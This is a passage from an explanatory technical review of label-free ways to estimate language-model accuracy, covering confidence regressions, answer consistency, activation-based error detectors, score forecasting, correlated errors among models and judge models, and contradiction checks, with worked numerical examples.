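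The prompt is part of the shift too. If B rewords its instructions or adds solved examples, accuracy on the same reports may change. Comparing many models is also difficult, because B can't train dozens of large ones and has only a few commercial ones to use. Agreement-on-the-line can work for fine-tuned copies of a language model, but only if the copies differ in the right way.

The table lists the main signals available without labels for B's reports.

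| Signal | Measured for each input | Estimate for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | Probability of the chosen answer | The average, or a regression fitted on other labeled tasks |
| Stated confidence | How sure the model says it is when asked | The average |
| Repeated samples | Share of samples that give the most common answer | The average, or a regression |
| Internal activations | A score calculated from the network's intermediate values | Share of scores above a cutoff fitted on labeled tasks |
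| Agreement | Whether two models give the same answer | The agreement rate, or an accuracy calculated from it |
| Judge model | Whether another model marks the answer as right | Share marked right |
| Task description | Nothing | A language model's forecast of the score |

### Learning from confidence on other tasks

Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, studied in-context learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model needs no further training. Their method works as follows:

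1. Run the model on many labeled datasets with various prompts. For each combination, sort the confidences and record 20 or 100 evenly spaced percentiles.
2. Train a small regression model to predict accuracy from these percentiles.
3. Calculate the percentiles for the new, unlabeled dataset and read off the predicted accuracy.

The confidences don't have to be calibrated. If datasets with confidences around 0.9 usually have 70% accuracy, the regression can learn that.

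The researchers tested this on 91 datasets with four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and never trained the regression on the datasets used to test it. The table gives mean absolute errors in points for the two larger models, using a regression built from decision trees. "Other datasets' average" means using the model's average score on the labeled datasets as the estimate. The closed-book questions, which the model answers from memory, are scored by F1 instead of accuracy.

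| Model and questions | Average true score | Other datasets' average | Average confidence | ATC | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU | 45.5% | 9.9 | 5.1 | 20.5 | 5.0 |
| LLaMA-13B, other multiple-choice | 50.3% | 11.4 | 8.6 | 24.1 | 11.5 |
| LLaMA-13B, closed-book | 29.3% | 13.1 | n/a | 31.8 | 9.0 |
| OPT-13B, MMLU | 26.8% | 4.3 | 6.2 | 24.7 | 4.5 |
| OPT-13B, other multiple-choice | 33.7% | 11.5 | 7.1 | 29.4 | 2.5 |
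| OPT-13B, closed-book | 19.3% | 18.0 | n/a | 30.3 | 6.0 |

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), one of the best methods for image classifiers, gave accuracy estimates that were off by 20 to 38 points across all 12 combinations of model and question type. A threshold fitted on one task probably doesn't suit another, because the same confidence can correspond to a different accuracy.

The best regression beat every simpler method in 8 of the 12 combinations and was, on average, as accurate as an estimate from 40 labeled examples per dataset. Some of the errors were small because there was little variation to predict. For example, OPT-13B's accuracy on MMLU was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and predicting the average accuracy did slightly better than the regression.

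Fu and colleagues also used the regression to choose a prompt for each dataset, but the chosen prompts achieved only 15.6% of the possible improvement over an average prompt. The method is therefore much better at telling an easy dataset from a hard one than at choosing between two prompts for a single dataset, such as B's reports.

These were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and Fu and colleagues warn that such training may damage calibration. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tried a similar approach on four models that had been trained this way (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B). They converted the rows of 31 tables into text and had the models predict one column from the others, without solved examples. This gave them 316 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting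 whether a patient has diabetes.

The best simple signal was the standard deviation of a model's predicted probabilities. A model that gives almost every patient the same probability can't be separating the sick from the healthy. Across the 31 main tasks, this signal explained 61% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance and 27% in Llama's. For GPT-4o mini, tasks with a standard deviation of at least 0.4 averaged an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for all tasks. Using the full distribution of probabilities, as Fu and colleagues did, added some information.

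Testing a model on one question about a group of people was surprisingly little help in predicting how well it would answer a different question about the same people. For GPT-4o mini, differences between tables explained only 19% of the variation in AUC, and differences between columns of the same table explained the rest. So even if a model predicts one known fact about B's patients well, B can't assume it will do the same for an unknown fact.

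The AUC in this study measures how well a model ranks people by risk, which is different from accuracy. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, and a model gives each of them a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.6. The AUC is 1, the highest possible value, but with a cutoff of 0.5 the model classifies everyone as sick and is right 20% of the time. Ren and colleagues often found a milder form of this problem, in which the probabilities were consistently too high or too low for a task.

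### Consistent answers that are wrong

Users can't see the probabilities of some commercial models, but they can ask the same question many times. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Ding analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Each student asked each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

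On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time, but that answer was right on only 48% of questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent (82%) and slightly more accurate (52%). Using consistency to estimate accuracy would overestimate it by 41 points for GPT-4.1 and 30 points for GPT-4.1 mini, and would rank the two models in the wrong order. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, GPT-4.1's consistency was 46% and its accuracy 17%.

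Across individual questions, more consistent answers were right more often in every comparison, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. But when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question were the same, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Part of the consistency came from a bias toward certain option positions.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, but three newer Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.7, showed the same overconfidence in an exploratory check. Ding also compared consistency with stated confidence on 50 GPQA questions. Consistency correlated more strongly with correctness (0.31 against 0.21), but the sample was too small to show which is better, and stated confidence was usable for only 39 questions.

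The measured accuracy of other models can be used to correct the scale of an estimate. *Operadic consistency* (2026) measures a type of consistency on questions that require several steps of reasoning. For each dataset, the study fitted a line relating this consistency to accuracy for eleven models and used it to predict the accuracy of a twelfth, with an average error of about 3 points. Fitting the line requires labels for that dataset, so the method is suited to evaluating a new model on an existing benchmark. Pham and colleagues' MetaEvaluator allows both the model and the target data to be new, but it needs labeled reference datasets for the same type of task.

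### Ranking single answers and estimating the average

A model's internal activations may contain signs of a mistake that don't appear in its answer. *Circe* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines three measurements to look for them. In each layer of the network, attention gathers information from other words and a feed-forward network processes it. The first measurement is whether the changes that attention causes in later feed-forward outputs point in the same direction as earlier attention updates. The second is how the internal representation moves from layer to layer, and the third is the average log-probability of the answer's words.

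A November 2026 study compared Circe with two probes trained with labels (ITI and MIND) and two versions of CoE, an earlier method that uses only the movement between layers. The table gives AUROC, the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, for answers from Llama 3 8B.

| Method | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) | MMLU |
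|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI (trained probe) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| MIND (trained probe) | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| CoE-R | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| CoE-C | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Circe | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The probes were close to chance (0.5) on every benchmark. ITI learned from ready-made answers to TruthfulQA questions and MIND from text based on Wikipedia, so neither had trained on the kind of answer it had to judge. ITI did poorly even on TruthfulQA when it had to judge the model's own answers. Circe's results aren't entirely label-free, because Miao and colleagues used labeled questions to weight its three measurements for each type of task. CoE needs no such weights, so its lead over the probes is better evidence for label-free methods.

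This comparison used one small model, and trained detectors don't always fail so badly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) trained a detector to find false claims that two models both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets and 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

These AUROCs don't estimate accuracy. Suppose every right answer scores 0.55 and every wrong one 0.50. The AUROC is 1 whether the model is right on 90% of questions or 10%, and the average score barely changes. Converting the scores into an accuracy requires a cutoff between 0.50 and 0.55. B would have to fit that cutoff on other tasks, and it might not transfer. Conversely, if every answer gets the same confidence, the AUROC is only 0.5, but the average confidence can still equal the accuracy.

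Miao and colleagues tested Circe's ranking on five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Average AUROC ranged from 0.66 on knowledge questions to 0.77 on mathematics, so even the ranking often places wrong answers above right ones.

### Forecasting a score from a description

One way to estimate accuracy uses a description of the task and no inputs. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), Park, Mendes and colleagues collected 2,290 published benchmark scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. With the help of a language model, they wrote a description of each task and test procedure, and removed dataset names and results. They then asked other models to predict each score from the description, on a scale from 0 to 100.

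GPT-5's forecasts were off by 14.8 points on average for results collected from 2025, compared with 23.0 points for always guessing the average. The error was almost the same for results from 2023 and 2024 (14.7 points), which suggests that the forecasts weren't based only on memorized published scores. Seven PhD students who each forecast 20 scores had an average error of 19.6 points.

An error of 15 points is too large for deciding whether B can rely on a model. GPT-5 was more useful for predicting which of two subsets of a benchmark would be harder, especially when their scores were far apart. Park and colleagues therefore suggest using forecasts to decide which benchmarks to build or run first. A forecast also can't account for anything missing from the task description. Two hospitals that describe their task in the same words get the same forecast, even if one has much messier reports.

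Ren and colleagues gave models a description of each table and the column to predict, then asked them to rate their own ability. The three smaller models' ratings were almost unrelated to their performance. GPT-4o's ratings were somewhat predictive of its performance, but less so than the spread of its predictions on actual rows.

### When two models make the same mistake

Suppose two language models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. They are both wrong on 24% of the questions, and on 60% of those they choose the same wrong option.

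| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 64% |
| Same wrong answer | 14.4% |
| Different wrong answers | 9.6% |
| One right, one wrong | 12% |

The models agree on 64 + 14.4 = 78.4% of questions. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, two models with accuracy a would agree on a share

a² + (1 − a)²/3

For a = 70%, independence would give only 52% agreement. An estimator that assumes independence, as the classical methods for comparing classifiers do, would solve for the accuracy that gives 78.4% agreement and get 88%, which is 18 points too high.

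Most of the error comes from the models failing on the same questions. If they still failed together on 24% of questions but picked their wrong options at random, they would agree on 72% and the estimate would be 84%. Using the agreement rate as the accuracy gives 78.4%, which is also too high but much closer. The correction for chance agreement makes the estimate worse here because most of the shared wrong answers aren't due to chance.

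The figure of 60% is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

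A judge model has the same weakness. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the judge answered each question itself and marked another model's answer as right if it matched. The judged accuracy is therefore the agreement rate, so if one model in the example judges the other, the judged accuracy is 78.4% instead of 70%. This method also underestimates the accuracy of models that are better than the judge. If the judge is right on 70% of questions and the tested model on 90%, they can agree on at most 80%. Kim and colleagues found both effects and recommend using labeled data to correct the judged accuracy for each pair of judge and model.

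Judges that mark free-text answers can be biased too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge others without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

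### Do more capable models share more mistakes?

Goel and colleagues measure similarity by how far agreement exceeds what independent mistakes would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Their full measure uses the models' probabilities, but a simpler version needs only their answers. In the four-option example, the simpler version gives (0.784 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.55, where 0 means independent mistakes and 1 means identical answers. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

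Kim and colleagues found the same trend. Their regression for the 71 models predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong. Some of this agreement could be due to errors in the answer key, because two good models that both gave the true answer would be counted as making the same mistake.

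Both studies used models released by early 2025. Evidence suggests that newer models' mistakes still overlap heavily, though it doesn't show whether the overlap has grown. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers in June 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the error correlations of every pair predicted only 2.3%, so pairwise correlations aren't enough to show how often a whole group fails. However, the problems have open-ended answers, so models that all fail may still disagree, which would at least be a sign that some of them are wrong.

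Adding judges therefore helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 between nine judge models. By the standard formula, k judges with average correlation r are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges, which here is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced almost none.

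Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families, a common remedy, made little difference. They studied 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, using probes to read from each model's activations whether it accepted a claim. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But both models accepted 8.9% of false claims in cross-family pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another type of probe, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

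This is because shared mistakes also depend on how often each model is wrong. If two models each accept a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation r, they both accept a share

p² + r·p(1 − p)

With p = 20%, reducing r from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers this from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing p to 15% instead lowers it to 6.8%. So B may gain more from a more accurate second model than from one made by a different company.

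### Contradictions as proof of error

Contradictions between a model's answers can reveal some of its mistakes without any assumptions about the data or how it has shifted. Suppose B asks a model to judge two claims about each report separately, "the tumor is larger than 2 cm" and "the tumor is 2 cm or smaller". Exactly one is true, so if the model accepts both or rejects both, exactly one of its two judgments is wrong. If this happens for 20% of reports, at least 10% of its judgments are wrong, so its accuracy on these claims is at most 90%.

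Gorbett and colleagues extended this to pairs of models. If both models accept both claims in a pair, they have both accepted the false one. In their example, two models share a mistake on 10 of 100 pairs of claims, and on 6 of those 10 both models also accept the true claim. B could prove those 6 shared mistakes without labels. On the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer when there are no labels.

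In experiments with the models' written answers, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of shared mistakes, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. Probes trained on both claims of each pair sometimes contradicted themselves much less often, and their contradictions revealed as few as 5% of shared mistakes. The check can therefore prove that a model is worse than B needs, but a model that never contradicts itself could still be wrong about every tumor.
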